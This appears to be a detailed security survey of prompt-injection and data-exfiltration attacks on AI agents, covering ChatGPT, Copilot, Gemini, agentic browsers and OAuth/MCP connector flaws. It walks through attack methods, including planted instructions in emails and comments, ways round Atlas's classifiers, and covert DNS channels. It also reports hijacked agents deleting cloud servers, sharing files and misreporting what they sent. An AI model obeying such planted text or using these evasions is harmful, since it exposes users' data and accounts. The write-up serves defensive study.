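### OpenAI's check against a web index

A ban on altering addresses did not stop ZombieAgent, which conveyed the secret through its choice of unaltered addresses. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* described a stricter check. A crawler, which visits public pages as a search engine's does, builds a list of addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, software looks for that exact address on the list. If it isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user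 that the link may contain information from the conversation.

A new address ending in somebody's name should fail this test because the crawler has never encountered it. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but found that inadequate. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, as Tenable's Bing links did, so a trusted address can lead to an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and users would learn to click through them.

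Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed on 16 December, and OpenAI doesn't mention ZombieAgent in its description, so it's unclear whether the index check was that fix. The check would have blocked the 37 addresses in the email unless the crawler had already recorded them. An attacker can get addresses recorded by publishing ordinary pages there and waiting for the crawler.

Rehberger made this point in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He wrote that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed for letters and digits. He had described a version of the trick in 2023, and OpenAI also acknowledges it in its technical paper on the check. He still considered the check a significant improvement.

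Such repairs can take months. Rehberger reported leaks through images to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft stopped its Bing chatbot from loading such images that May. OpenAI added the first url_safe check in December, but left it out of ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. Rehberger therefore considers uneven adoption a remaining risk, since an OpenAI developer who adds a feature may not know the check exists.

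OpenAI claims only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the address itself. A page that passes may still contain false information or planted instructions. A user who dismisses the warning can still send the data. People with especially sensitive material can turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits or disables live browsing and deep research, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

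### How much a choice of address can reveal

If an agent may open any one of N permitted addresses, its choice carries at most log2(N) bits of information. A choice between two addresses carries up to one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and each doubling of the number of addresses adds up to one more.

Each request to one of ZombieAgent's 37 addresses therefore carries at most log2(37), or about 5.2, bits. A nine-character string takes nine requests, which together carry up to about 47 bits. ShadowLeak could send a full name and street address in a single request, so a channel limited to fixed addresses carries much less data per request. The next table shows how the number of requests falls as N grows, assuming the agent may reuse addresses and the attacker sees the requests in order.

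| Permitted addresses (N) | Most bits per request | Requests for a nine-character string | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 47 | 20 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 3 | 1 |

Login codes often have six digits and often arrive by email. An attacker with 1,000 indexed pages could assign one to each number from 000 to 999 and obtain such a code in two requests, three digits at a time. Rehberger suggested that attackers might expand to thousands of addresses. The planted instructions would then have to explain a larger mapping to the model, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. The four-request figure for 37 addresses is also a theoretical minimum, since reaching it requires the model to convert the code into another number system, whereas sending one digit at a time takes six requests.

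Rehberger proposed that OpenAI either cache pages for a few minutes, so that repeat visits would load a stored copy, or forbid the agent to visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt the simple scheme of using one address per character. The attacker would receive the name "anna" as "an", because the repeated letters would produce no new requests.

An attacker who plans for this loses much less. Nine different addresses can be chosen from 37 and ordered in 37 × 36 × ... × 29 ways, which can encode about 45 bits instead of 47. If the requests also arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which nine addresses the agent opened, and the maximum drops to about 27 bits. The attacker can recover the full 47 bits by using a separate set of 37 addresses for each of the nine positions, 333 in total, because the agent then never repeats an address and the order of arrival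 doesn't matter.

A limit on total visits is harder to evade by adding pages. An agent allowed k visits to an attacker's site with N pages reveals at most k × log2(N) bits, so three visits to a site with 37 pages reveal about 16 bits, or three characters. To double the information in each visit, the attacker must square the number of pages, from 37 to 1,369. But legitimate research often involves reading many pages on one site, and an attacker with several sites could split the visits among them.

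None of these limits would stop very small leaks. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction to open a certain indexed page only if the mailbox mentions a takeover. The attacker would then learn whether it does from a single visit to the page or the lack of one.

### Channels that bypass the address check

ChatGPT can also run code, which can communicate without opening a web page. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), the security company Check Point reports finding such a route in the environment where ChatGPT analyses data. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections there, but programs could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

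When a program looks up a domain name, the system passes the query along to a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run this server and receive any data the program encodes in the first part of the name, even though the program never connects to a website. The attacker can also send data back in the reply. Check Point's researchers used replies to send commands into the environment and run them there.

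The attack began when a user pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT or used a custom version of ChatGPT that an attacker had built. The researchers built one that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, it sent the patient's name and the model's medical assessment to the researchers' server. ChatGPT showed no warning and asked for no approval. According to Check Point Research, this was because the model treated the environment as unable to send data out and so did not recognise the transfer. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not.

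OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The researchers demonstrated the leak in ordinary conversations, not in deep research, though deep research also runs code.

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research reported a second hidden channel, this one between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT ran each user's code in a separate container, an isolated environment that could not contact other users' containers. But all the containers downloaded software packages from the same internal server. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach text to an entry on that server, and any other container could read the text.

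The victim first had to enter the attacker's prompt or use a conversation the attacker had shared. During one ordinary reply, ChatGPT then picked up further instructions from the server, read mail through the victim's Gmail connection and left it on the server for the attacker's own ChatGPT session to collect. An address check would not have helped either, because the stolen mail travelled through OpenAI's own systems without a request to any outside website. OpenAI has blocked this attack.

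### Gemini and Copilot

Researchers have found related flaws in Google's and Microsoft's workplace assistants, which search an organisation's mail and documents for employees. Noma Security, an AI security company, discovered the Google flaw, GeminiJack, in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of workplace assistants, and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

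In GeminiJack, the attacker only had to send an employee a document, a calendar invitation or an email containing instructions. After a search brought the instructions into the assistant's context, the assistant placed company data in the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. The attack required no click, like ShadowLeak, but the data left through the user's browser, as in EchoLeak. Google resolved the problem by November 2025. A Noma researcher told SC Media that Google had not disclosed how, so outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked the image, the planted instructions or both.

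SearchLeak, which affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot for companies, required the victim to click a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) shows how its researchers combined three flaws:

- The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, and the part of the address meant for search terms held instructions. Copilot carried them out as a prompt and searched the victim's mailbox.
- Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained the subject line of an email. Microsoft's software would have turned the image into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing.
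- Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved sites, one of which was Bing. The image request went to Bing's image search, and Bing's servers then fetched a picture from the attacker's address, with the subject line included in the request.

Fixing any one of the three flaws would have stopped the theft. Bing served as a trusted relay, as it had in Tenable's attack on ChatGPT. Both attacks support OpenAI's argument against relying on lists of approved sites.

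Varonis, which sells security products, demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, which can be serious when the subject contains a login code. It infers the risk to salary records and acquisition plans from what Copilot can search, and its account doesn't show anyone extracting them. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, its highest severity level, and has fixed it on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* treats the report as a research demonstration.

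Varonis had already used a link that starts a prompt against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found, this time in both the personal and company versions. The flaw let a crafted link run a prompt without the user's consent and could be used to extract private data, which suggests that Microsoft had trouble blocking such links. The account of this flaw in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) is an AI-generated summary, so its details need more caution than those of SearchLeak.

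## Demonstrated attacks through logged-in browser sessions

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used access that the victim had granted to ChatGPT through OAuth. Attacks on an agentic browser instead use the victim's logged-in sessions in that browser. According to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, OpenAI first combined deep research with Operator, an agent that used websites through a browser on a remote server. It then put the agent into a browser on the user's own computer with ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025.

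### Using a session without stealing its cookie

An attacker who misleads a browser agent does not need to copy the session cookie, because the browser attaches it to the agent's requests just as it does to the user's. The requests also come from the user's usual computer, so a device check would normally pass. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, points out that agents built as browser extensions automatically inherit the user's active sessions.

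*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat context, outside servers such as the one running the model, individual websites, and the wider internet. Text that the agent reads on one website enters the chat context, which the agent uses when it types on the next website, so private data can move from a mailbox to a stranger's form. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the code in web pages.

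Agents also get around a defence against cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the visitor's browser submit a form to another site, such as a bank, with that site's cookie attached. Many sites now put a random value in their own forms and reject submissions without it. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the value. But a browser agent can open and fill in the bank's own form, which already contains the value. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* argues that agentic browsers have brought request forgery back because they are designed to act for the user on every site.

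### Seven browsers tested at the University of Washington

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested how far seven products let an agent bypass the separation between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the tests by hand on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets ChatGPT operate pages itself.

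The researchers built web pages about a fictional person called Alice. One page stated that Alice likes cats. It also contained a frame, which is a second page displayed within the first, as many advertisements are. The framed page came from a different domain and stated that Alice likes horses. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read content from both sites. Other pages contained hidden text, a fact that changed with the visitor's cookie, and input fields for ordinary text and a password.

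A product counted as performing an action if it did so at least once. When it failed or refused, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in new chats. An agent that performs an action one time in five would fail four attempts in a row about 41% of the time, so some of the "no" entries below may be wrong. The tests also often can't distinguish an action that the software makes impossible from one that the model declines but might perform if asked differently.

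| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read tabs from other sites | Read a masked password | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
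| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

All seven products had access to pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode had this access only after the user chose its logged-in setting. According to Futurism's *Agent Grift*, OpenAI said agent mode would not be logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the setting persists once chosen, so a single approval can cover later tasks.

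Firefox restricted its agent the most. The agent received the text of the outer page only when the user pressed a summary button, and that text gave no sign that the page contained frames. Edge kept its agent away from frames but let it read every open tab without asking. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the study, but the paper reports the weakness with tabs as plainly as its other findings.

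To steal data across sites, an attacker needs an agent that reads content from a site the attacker doesn't control, can type or submit something, and follows the attacker's planted instructions. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the first two conditions, so whether the theft succeeds in these products depends on whether the model resists the instructions.

The working proof was on Atlas:

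1. The user opens a page that contains a frame from another site.
2. The page contains instructions for any AI asked to summarise it.
3. The user asks ChatGPT for a summary.
4. ChatGPT reads both the page and the frame, and types a summary of both into a form on the page.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker's server receives the contents of the frame.

The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice, because a malicious advertisement in a webmail page could steal the user's messages. A page that steals from a frame would usually get little of value, since banks and mail services commonly prevent other sites from framing them and browsers often withhold cookies from framed pages.

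The paper calls this a full proof of concept but describes the planted instructions as simplified. In the separate test behind the table's last column, the user told the agent to take any action the page specified. An agent that complied was arguably obeying its user, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a stranger could mislead Atlas. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had no complete injection attack. That objection is reasonable but doesn't address the finding that only the model's judgement separated the two sites.

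Roesner and Kohlbrenner also identified an attack that requires no planted instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined facts from earlier chats about different websites. If the user once asked about a fake bank page, the page's telephone number could enter the chat history, and the agent might later give it as the real bank's number. The researchers didn't carry out this attack, but near the end of their experiments Comet listed seven of Alice's animals from pages they had visited earlier.

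The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in substance. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but a later University of Washington account says the company declined the findings. Using a new benchmark, a second academic study, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), also found that current agentic browsers frequently violate the policy.

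### One email to Claude in Chrome

Zenity, the security company behind AgentFlayer, demonstrated complete attacks, which the Washington study did not. On 5 August 2026, its researchers presented attacks on five agentic browsers at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They call the class of weakness PleaseFix and the main technique intent collision. The planted instructions present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and the agent combines the two into one plan.

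Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension. The researchers sent the victim a friendly email about meeting for coffee. It also contained hidden text, passages that imitated the structure of a conversation with Claude, and instructions inside an image. The attack began when the victim asked Claude to summarise recent emails.

Claude in Chrome can run JavaScript on any site the user has open, and it was the only product in the Washington tests that did so. Claude refused code that looked dangerous, including disguised code, so the researchers asked it to load a software package from their own server and generate a random identifier. The package produced an identifier but also ran a program that Claude hadn't examined. That program requested the victim's emails from Gmail, using the session cookie that the browser attached, and sent them to the researchers.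 Claude then delivered the summary the victim had asked for.

Claude in Chrome's mode that asks before acting gave no protection against the first step, because the tool that runs JavaScript didn't require approval for each site. In the next attack, the instructions caused Claude to propose a plan that included Google Drive. The plan looked reasonable for the task, and after the victim approved it, the program shared every file in the victim's Drive with the attacker's account. The attack wasn't strictly zero-click, since it needed that approval. Changing the Google password afterwards would not have helped, because the attacker was already an authorised collaborator on each file.

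The researchers also used login codes in the victim's mailbox to take over accounts on other services. In the attack on Slack, the attacker's server entered the victim's email address on Slack's login page, and Slack sent a code to the victim's Gmail. The program in the victim's browser found the code and forwarded it to the attacker, who finished logging in. The attacker's server used a second copy of Claude to fill in the login form and solve the CAPTCHA.

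The researchers reset the victim's password on X in a similar way. They also took over the victim's Claude.ai account by intercepting its emailed login link. This gave them access to the victim's past chats, uploaded files and any connectors the victim had set up, such as Gmail or Google Drive. An attack that began in a browser session could therefore go on to use OAuth connections, which don't depend on that browser staying open.

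When two-factor login uses a code sent by email, anyone who can read the mailbox can get the code, as the agent could here. The same mailbox often receives password-reset messages, so access to it can be enough to bypass both the password and the code. An authenticator app or hardware key would have kept the second factor out of Gmail, but it would not have protected the Gmail session itself, which was already open.

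In the Washington tests, Claude refused a page's simple instructions, citing its security rules. That refusal was a poor guide to how Claude would respond to a more elaborate email, because Zenity had already reported its first successful attack by then.

Zenity reported the injection on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second report as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January the first report was closed as "informative", and Anthropic told Zenity that the second didn't qualify for its disclosure programme. According to Zenity, the weaknesses were still present when it published in August, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported them as unpatched.

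### What Atlas's safeguards stopped

Zenity considered Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it had tested. Atlas couldn't open files or reach running programs on the user's computer, which ruled out several attacks that worked on other products. The researchers instead targeted the accounts the user was logged in to.

The first attack begins with a comment under a popular post on X. A user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment directs the agent to the attacker's website. There, the attacker claims that signing up requires a few tasks in a practice copy of WhatsApp. The agent then opens the real WhatsApp Web, where the user is logged in, and sends a phishing message to every contact. In the second attack, the same kind of comment leads Atlas to fill the user's Amazon cart and change the delivery address to the attacker's.

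Several safeguards interrupted these attacks while the researchers were developing them.

| Safeguard in Atlas | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that judges the page | A page that listed the malicious steps openly | It judged one screen at a time, so the researchers spread the steps over a long page |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | The instructions in English | It missed them in Hebrew |
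| Check on sensitive sites | Opening WhatsApp Web from the attacker's page | It judged whether the user wanted the visit, and a better pretext satisfied it |
| Rule to ask before sending a message | Sending without confirmation | The planted text supplied a confirmation in the user's name |
| Block on the final purchase button | Every attempt to press it | The researchers never broke it |

The first four safeguards relied on a model to judge whether something looked suspicious or whether the user had agreed to it. Zenity Labs attributes the purchase block to a fixed limit in the program's code, which no wording could change. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past it without success. But the block covered only one button, and they completed the purchase by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order.

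Rufus was also a confused deputy, because it couldn't detect that the request came from a hijacked agent. OpenAI could hardly have prevented this by restricting which buttons the agent could click, since it would have had to anticipate every assistant on every shopping site.

The Washington table shows that Atlas in Agent Mode did not read other tabs, but Zenity found that it moved easily between them. The two teams may have used different versions of Atlas, but they also gave it different tasks. The Washington test required the agent to answer from two open tabs at once. An agent that visits one site after another doesn't need to see both at once, because what it has read stays in its context.

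Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged on 17 February that prompt injection posed meaningful risks in such products, but issued no patch. Zenity accepts that OpenAI had no single flaw to correct, because the browser is meant to read pages and act on them. Zenity's report gives no success rates. The company sells protection for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding the same week.

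### Comet, Gemini and Edge

In *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a summary of a later talk, Zenity's co-founder attributes each product's weakness to a design choice. Atlas crosses the boundary between sites, Claude runs scripts on any site, Comet opens the user's files, and Gemini and Edge can reach programs on the user's computer.

Zenity published its first attack on Perplexity's Comet in March 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that it began with a calendar invitation that looked like a real meeting request. Comet then read files on the user's computer. It could also use the browser extension of the password manager 1Password if the user had left it unlocked. The attacker obtained all the passwords stored there, and the user lost access to them. The Zenity announcement says the attack didn't break 1Password itself, because the agent acted within a session the user had legitimately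 opened.

The Black Hat attacks went beyond reading data. Comet gave the attackers remote control of the computer through AI programs that the user had installed there. Gemini in Chrome and Edge blocked access to such local programs at first, but Zenity quickly got around this. Gemini then deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database. In the Washington tests six months earlier, Edge's agent couldn't type on a page. Presumably, Microsoft had since extended the agent's powers, or Zenity used a mode that the university didn't test. Comparisons of browser agents' permissions can be out of date within months.

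Zenity also showed that a website could plant false entries in the browsing history, which the agent later reads as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone deletes the history. This resembles the chat-history problem that Roesner and Kohlbrenner described, except that the browser stores the attacker's text in its history.

Vendors disagreed about whether the attacks required fixes. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity bypassed the fix twice. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others described the behaviour as intended, but it does not say which response Google or Microsoft gave. The status of the attacks on Comet, Gemini and Edge is therefore less certain than that of the attacks on Claude and Atlas, for which Zenity published the vendors' replies with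 their dates.

### Comments, links and hostile extensions

Before Zenity's attack with a comment on X, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a similar attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. They put instructions in a Reddit comment and had a user ask Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the email address in the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, so the attacker only had to read the thread to get them. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and Brave added after publication that the problem still wasn't fully solved.

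CometJacking, which the security company LayerX described that October, needed no malicious page. The victim clicked a link whose address contained a prompt for Comet, a method also used in the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The prompt instructed Comet to collect data from its memory and from connected services such as Gmail, encode it in Base64 and send it to the attacker. Perplexity told LayerX that it saw no security impact. That position is hard to defend if the link works as described, because a single click could give the attacker the victim's email.

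A malicious browser extension can command an agent more directly. In 2026 LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude in Chrome that attackers could exploit only if the victim had also installed a malicious extension. Claude's extension accepted messages from scripts running on claude.ai, on the assumption that they came from Anthropic. But other extensions can also run scripts there, and Claude's extension didn't check which program had sent a message. The malicious extension needed no special permissions because it used Claude's.

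Claude still asked for approval before sensitive actions, but LayerX found that repeatedly sending "yes" eventually got past this check, because the software didn't tie an approval to a particular action. Claude also refused some requests outright, such as sharing certain company files with outsiders. The malicious extension then removed words like "private" from the page and relabelled the "Share" button "Request feedback". It told Claude to press the button, and Claude shared the file. In other tests, LayerX copied source code from a private GitHub project, and had Claude email an outsider a summary of the last five messages and delete the sent copy.

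LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it and would remove the part of the program that accepted the messages. Its 6 May release kept that part but added approval screens that a malicious extension couldn't click through. LayerX called the fix partial and got around the screens by starting Claude in the mode that acts without asking, even when the user hadn't chosen that mode.

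Other researchers found similar flaws. The security company Koi reported that a website could send prompts to Claude's extension even when no malicious extension was present, and advised users to check their version number. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found that a hostile extension could hijack the Gemini panel in Chrome. Google released a fix in early January 2026.

These flaws are easier to repair than intent collision because a programmer can make an extension verify who sent a message. An email reaches Claude through the proper route, and the hard part is deciding what its text should be allowed to cause. A fix for ClaudeBleed would not stop the coffee email attack, and a model that resisted every planted instruction might still obey a command that its own extension presented as coming from the user.

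### The end of Atlas and the move to cloud browsers

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would retire Atlas. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) gives 9 August as the shutdown date, and an OpenAI help page also told users to save their history and open tabs before then. Zenity therefore published its attacks four days before Atlas shut down, and nearly seven months after reporting them.

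TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* quotes OpenAI as planning to help users move to ChatGPT, and Atlas's features moved there too. According to Android Authority, the ChatGPT desktop app gained a fuller browser with tabs, a password manager and automatic form filling. ChatGPT Work gained a cloud browser, and Chrome users got a ChatGPT side panel. Retiring Atlas removed the program that the researchers had attacked, but OpenAI still offers agents that read and act on websites. The old attacks may or may not work unchanged on these products.

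The move also created a smaller risk. OpenAI offered to export cookies from Atlas where possible and warned users to treat the files as sensitive. A thief with one of these files could use many accounts at once from another computer.

If the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work stays signed in between tasks, an attacker could use that session through a planted instruction, just as on a laptop. The published evidence for this is indirect. The Washington study left out agents designed mainly for automated browsing, such as Google's Project Mariner, but says they are likely to share many of the same weaknesses because they also act with the user's authority. Zenity's Black Hat attacks targeted browsers that run on the user's computer. Even a cloud browser logged in to only an email account could expose other accounts whose login codes are sent there.

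## Attacks on the OAuth connection itself

An attacker who holds an OAuth token for a user's mailbox can read the mail directly, without misleading a model. The attacker may get such a token if the user, the AI platform or the connected service misses a check during the OAuth flow. Each connector that uses OAuth adds another flow in which a check could be missed. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's connectors, counted 32 from OpenAI, 29 of which require OAuth, and 856 MCP connectors from third parties.

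### Consent to a hostile application

In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application with a service such as Microsoft and sends the user to Microsoft's own consent page. The user logs in there, so the attacker never sees the password. If the user approves the scopes, Microsoft issues a token to the attacker's application. The user is mistaken only about who owns the application.

Datadog Security Labs' *Cophish* (2025) describes an attack that uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat agents, to trick people into authorizing a malicious application. The attacker builds an agent, rather than misleading an existing one, and gives it a "Login" button that leads to the application's consent page. Microsoft hosts the agent, so the link the victim receives points to a Microsoft domain. Once the victim approves, the agent can send the token to an address the attacker controls.

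Datadog Security Labs presents CoPhish as a scenario. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls it a campaign, but that is not evidence of actual victims. Microsoft described CoPhish as social engineering and said in October 2025 that it planned to address the problem. It is uncertain whether Microsoft has done so.

The precautions in TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* include multi-factor login and limiting which applications employees can approve. Multi-factor login does little against this attack because the victim completes the login properly. Limiting approvals helps more because Microsoft then refuses to issue the token.

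### The ChatGPT plugin flaws

Before ChatGPT had connectors, it had plugins, which were add-ons from outside developers. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) warned that a malicious plugin could show a fake login page for another service, or abuse access that the user had granted it for a legitimate purpose. Salt Labs, the research group of Salt Security, found three more weaknesses in 2023 and published them in 2024 in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Extensions Allowed Access to Accounts on Third-Party Websites*.

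An application that receives an authorization code needs to check that the same user's browser began the flow. It usually does this by sending a random value, called state, with the browser and checking that the same value comes back with the code. ChatGPT didn't check that the user had started installing a plugin, according to a Hacker News report reposted by Vulners. An attacker could obtain a code approving a malicious plugin and send it to the victim in a link. ChatGPT would then install the plugin in the victim's account, where it could collect data the victim shared.

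This attack adds something to the victim's account, so the victim may not notice it. The same mistake in a current connector could attach the attacker's Google Drive to the victim's research agent. The agent would then read documents the attacker put there, and it might save reports where the attacker could open them.

Salt demonstrated another weakness on Charts, a plugin from Kesem AI, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Plugin Vulnerabilities Exposed Data, Accounts*. Charts didn't validate the return address in login links, so an attacker could change it to their own. If a victim clicked the altered link, the code went to the attacker, who could use it to take over the victim's account with the plugin. A service can prevent this by accepting only a return address that exactly matches one registered beforehand.

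The remaining weakness was in PluginLab, a platform for building plugins, which failed to authenticate users properly. Through AskTheCode, a plugin built on PluginLab, an attacker could take over a victim's GitHub account without the victim clicking anything.

The vendors fixed all three weaknesses, and TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no sign of exploitation. OpenAI stopped new plugin installations on 19 March 2024. Both kinds of OAuth mistake were already known. *Mitigating CSRF attacks on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect* (2018) reported that defences against forged requests work in principle but developers often fail to deploy them.

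### A proxy that shares one identity

A service can check a return address only against one registered in advance. OpenAI registered ChatGPT's return address with Google, but an MCP server may have to work with AI applications that its developer has never heard of. Many servers therefore let an application register itself automatically and choose its own return address, a process called dynamic client registration in OAuth.

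Automatic registration becomes dangerous when the MCP server is a proxy, which passes requests from AI applications to another service. The other service treats the proxy as a single application with a single client ID, the identifier of an OAuth application. All the proxy's users share this ID. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers, explains how an attacker can exploit the arrangement. With a document service behind the proxy, the attack runs as follows:

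1. The user connects a research agent to the proxy. The proxy sends the user's browser to the document service, where the user logs in and approves the proxy.
2. The document service stores a cookie in the browser recording that this user has approved the proxy's client ID.
3. The attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls. The proxy accepts it automatically.
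4. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for this new application.
5. The user clicks the link, and the proxy sends the browser to the document service under the same shared client ID.
6. The document service finds the cookie and skips the consent page. It returns the browser to the proxy with a code.
7. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
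8. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token to the proxy and can now use the document service as the user.

The proxy is a confused deputy here. The user consented to the proxy acting for the research agent, but the proxy used that consent for the attacker's application. The document service received the same client ID in both cases, so it could not distinguish the attacker's application from the agent.

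The usual checks don't stop this attack. The return address passes exact matching because the attacker registered it. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker wrote the request and therefore has its secret.

The proxy must show its own consent page before it sends the browser onward. The page has to name the application, list the scopes and display the return address, and the proxy must record each user's approval separately for each application. The proxy must store the state value in the browser only after the user approves. If it stores the value earlier, an attacker can craft a request that skips the consent page.

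A similar flaw can occur in proxies that store the AI application's return address in the OAuth state value to redirect the user there at the end. If the proxy doesn't protect this value from tampering, an attacker can replace the address and receive the authorization code. Keeping the address on the proxy and sending out only a random reference to it prevents this.

### Why a token must name its service

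An attacker can also exploit a service that accepts tokens issued for another service. Suppose a company's calendar and payroll servers both accept tokens issued by the same authorization server. An employee's agent sends its token to the calendar server with every request. If the payroll server accepts any unexpired token from that authorization server, someone who controls the calendar server can send the agent's token to the payroll server and read salary records.

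The current MCP rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), prevent this by binding each token to a named service, called its audience. The AI application has to give the address of the MCP server it will use, both when it sends the user to log in and when it exchanges the code. The authorization server can then issue a token for that address alone, and the MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The binding works only if the authorization server supports it, but applications have to send the address either way.

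The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from the AI application to another service. The other service might treat the request as the MCP server's own, or accept the token on the basis that the MCP server had already checked it. Its logs could record the wrong sender, which makes an attack harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through an MCP server that forwards tokens without checking them.

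An MCP server that needs data from another service must therefore obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server. This avoids having one token that works in too many places, but it also makes the MCP server an OAuth client, which creates the arrangement that the shared-identity attack exploits. The developer must now connect two authorization flows correctly.

### What changed in the specification in 2025 and 2026

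MCP acquired these protections in stages. The early history in the table comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The change lists from Model Context Protocol (2025, 2026) add details of the last two versions.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
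| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; automatic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Tokens bound to a named server; servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Applications preferably identify themselves by a web address; they can request further scopes when needed |
| July 2026 | Applications check which authorization server sent a response and keep stored client credentials tied to their issuer; automatic registration deprecated |

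In the method preferred since November 2025, an application's client ID is the web address of a document that lists the application's name and permitted return addresses. This makes impersonation harder than under automatic registration, because an attacker can't publish a document on somebody else's domain.

However, many AI applications run on the user's own computer and receive the code at a local address. A malicious program on that computer can present the genuine application's document and listen at a local address too, so the user sees the genuine name on the consent page. The rules require the page to display the host name of the return address and recommend an extra warning for applications that use only local addresses.

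The response check added in July 2026 addresses the mix-up attack. An AI application may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the application send that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the application sends its PKCE secret to the attacker's server along with the code.

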